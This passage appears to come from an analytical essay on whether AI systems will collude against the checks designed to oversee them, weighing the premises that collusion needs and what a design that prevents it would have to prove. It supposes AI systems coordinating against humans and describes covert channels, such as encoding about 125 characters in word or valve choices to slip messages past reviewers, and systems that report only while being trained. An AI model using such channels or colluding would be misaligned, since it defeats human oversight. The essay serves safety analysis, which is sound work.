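Defenders of the claim often argue that collusion becomes more certain as systems become more capable. That is plausible for about half the premises.

| Premise | Effect of greater capability |
|---|---|
| Aims beyond the task | None by itself; it depends on training |
| A joint gain | Small, though the systems may find outcomes that the designers overlooked |
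| Enough knowledge | More plausible, because the systems can infer more from less |
| A channel or similar reasoning | More plausible, because they can hide messages better and predict one another |
| Enforcement or verification | More plausible, especially if they can analyse each other's code |
| One agreement | Probably more plausible, but early commitments can still clash |
| Every informer joins | None by itself; a more capable critic is also better at exposing a plan |
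| Better than any human offer | More plausible, because a plot is more likely to succeed and people are less able to keep their promises |
| No design prevents it | Unclear; capable systems are harder to test, but they can also help designers |

Greater capability mostly affects whether systems could carry out a plan, and does much less to explain why they would all want to.

Drexler complains that popular accounts of doom rely far too heavily on a combination of assumptions: that AI systems are "entities" that will "inevitably" coordinate, that "all" of them will take part and that they "will rebel". If the first eight premises each had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be only 43%. At 95% each, it would be 66%. But the premises aren't independent. Systems that can read one another's code, for example, probably meet the premises about knowledge,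 channels and enforcement together. Collusion can also arise when some premises are false, so neither percentage is a good estimate of how likely it is. Both do show that a list of individually plausible premises can fall far short of making collusion inevitable.

### Weaker claims

Some people who argue that AI systems will collude may mean that collusion is typical rather than inevitable. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), an essay that compares two views of advanced AI, expects AI systems to have better tools for cooperation than people do, and therefore to cooperate more with each other than with us. It notes that the US constitution works only because politicians have a limited ability to collude.

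For collusion to be typical, the first eight premises, or substitutes for them, must hold in most of the arrangements people actually use. Instead of the ninth, the claim needs a prediction that developers will seldom choose designs that prevent collusion, which depends more on cost and habit than on logic. Better tools for cooperation also support only some of the premises, because they make collusion easier without supplying a motive. Most judges and lawyers, for example, don't want to fix trials, even though sharing a language, a profession and a courtroom would make it easy.

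Yudkowsky's narrower claim, about the systems that developers can produce before it is too late, does need the ninth premise, but only for methods that will be available in time. So a good design that took thirty years to develop would not refute him.

Others may hold that the probability of collusion approaches 1 as capability grows. The commenter who took a position between Yudkowsky and Drexler believes this about two AIs that debate without constraints. This claim allows collusion to fail at any particular level of capability. It assumes that the premises about knowledge, channels, enforcement and agreement become true as systems improve. It also assumes that the systems want a joint gain, which capability doesn't guarantee.

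Even if the claim is true of every fixed design, designers might be able to keep collusion unlikely by adding critics as capability grows. Suppose that a critic of capability c joins a plot with probability 1 − 1/c, that critics decide independently, and that one refusal exposes the plot. With n critics, the plot succeeds with probability (1 − 1/c)ⁿ. For any fixed n, this approaches 1 as c grows. At c = 100, two critics both join 98% of the time, but 300 critics all join only about 5% of the time. Designers can keep the probability near 5% as c grows by using three critics for every unit of capability. As in the earlier examples, this doesn't work if the critics are copies.

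A third position is that collusion is robust only among goal-directed agents, and Christiano broadly accepts something close to it. This makes the first premise true by definition, but the proof still needs the other premises, including those about joint gain, knowledge and agreement. The ninth premise now covers only arrangements of goal-directed agents. Even goal-directed agents wouldn't always collude, because two with exactly opposed aims have no joint gain, and one whose goal is to protect people would expose a plot against them. To conclude that AI checks are useless, defenders of this position must also show that developers can't get good enough checks from systems that aren't goal-directed.

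### A proof that collusion can be prevented

Drexler's side needs only one successful design, but a proof that it succeeds would also have to state its assumptions. A draft might read, "Designers can build and recognise an arrangement in which systems above capability c do useful work and the probability of a joint policy in R is below some small number." Drexler observes that people can have good reason to believe something they can't formally prove, which is true of most engineering and applies equally to his opponents.

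Such a proof would first have to assume that designers can isolate the systems, which means controlling every input, including those nobody thinks of as messages, such as the software service that OpenAI's agents used. Even with perfect security, a reviewer still has to read the plan. If a plan contains 1,000 places where the planner can choose between two equally good wordings, those choices can carry 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of ordinary text, which is enough for a short proposal. Designers could have another system reword the plan, but the planner could still encode a message in the design itself, for example by choosing between two equally good valves. The proof would need to establish a limit on how much information could pass this way, or show that the reviewer would have no reason to act on it.

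Designers would also have to verify that the systems differ in the ways that matter. Suppose people plant one flaw in each of 10,000 plans, and two critics each miss 5% of the flaws. If their errors were independent, about 25 flaws would get past both critics. If 400 do, the critics have much the same blind spots, even if their makers say they have separate origins. This test is useful and easy to run, but it measures accidental errors. Two critics whose errors are independent could still make the same deliberate choice if they recognised a real opportunity to collude. A proof would need a measure of how similarly they would decide in a situation that neither has encountered.

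Shaping the systems' decision theory, as Christiano suggests, raises a similar problem. One agent might treat its choice as independent of everyone else's, while another treats it as linked to its copies' choices. The two behave identically whenever no copies are involved, so designers can't distinguish them by training on those cases. Designers could include cases with copies and reward reporting, but a system that only wanted to pass training would report there too. The proof would have to assume that what a system learns in training carries over to real work, or that designers can examine its reasoning directly.

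The arrangement must also remain useful, since a critic that rejects everything or a planner that isn't allowed to learn anything would never collude but would be useless. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay on how developers might make powerful AI safe, suggests leaving some kinds of information out of a system's training or making it care only about the short run, in the hope that such limited systems could still do valuable work, including research on how to achieve safety without the limits. This is another assumption, and it conflicts with some of the others, because a critic that knows less about the world is less able to join a plot but may also miss flaws that depend on what it doesn't know.

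Drexler expects smarter systems to make every role in his arrangement more effective, and says that the arrangement reduces risk without eliminating it. A proof would have to quantify how often a dangerous plan gets through and how much good work the arrangement does compared with a single unrestricted agent. The comparison matters because some developers would probably choose the agent if the arrangement cost ten times as much.
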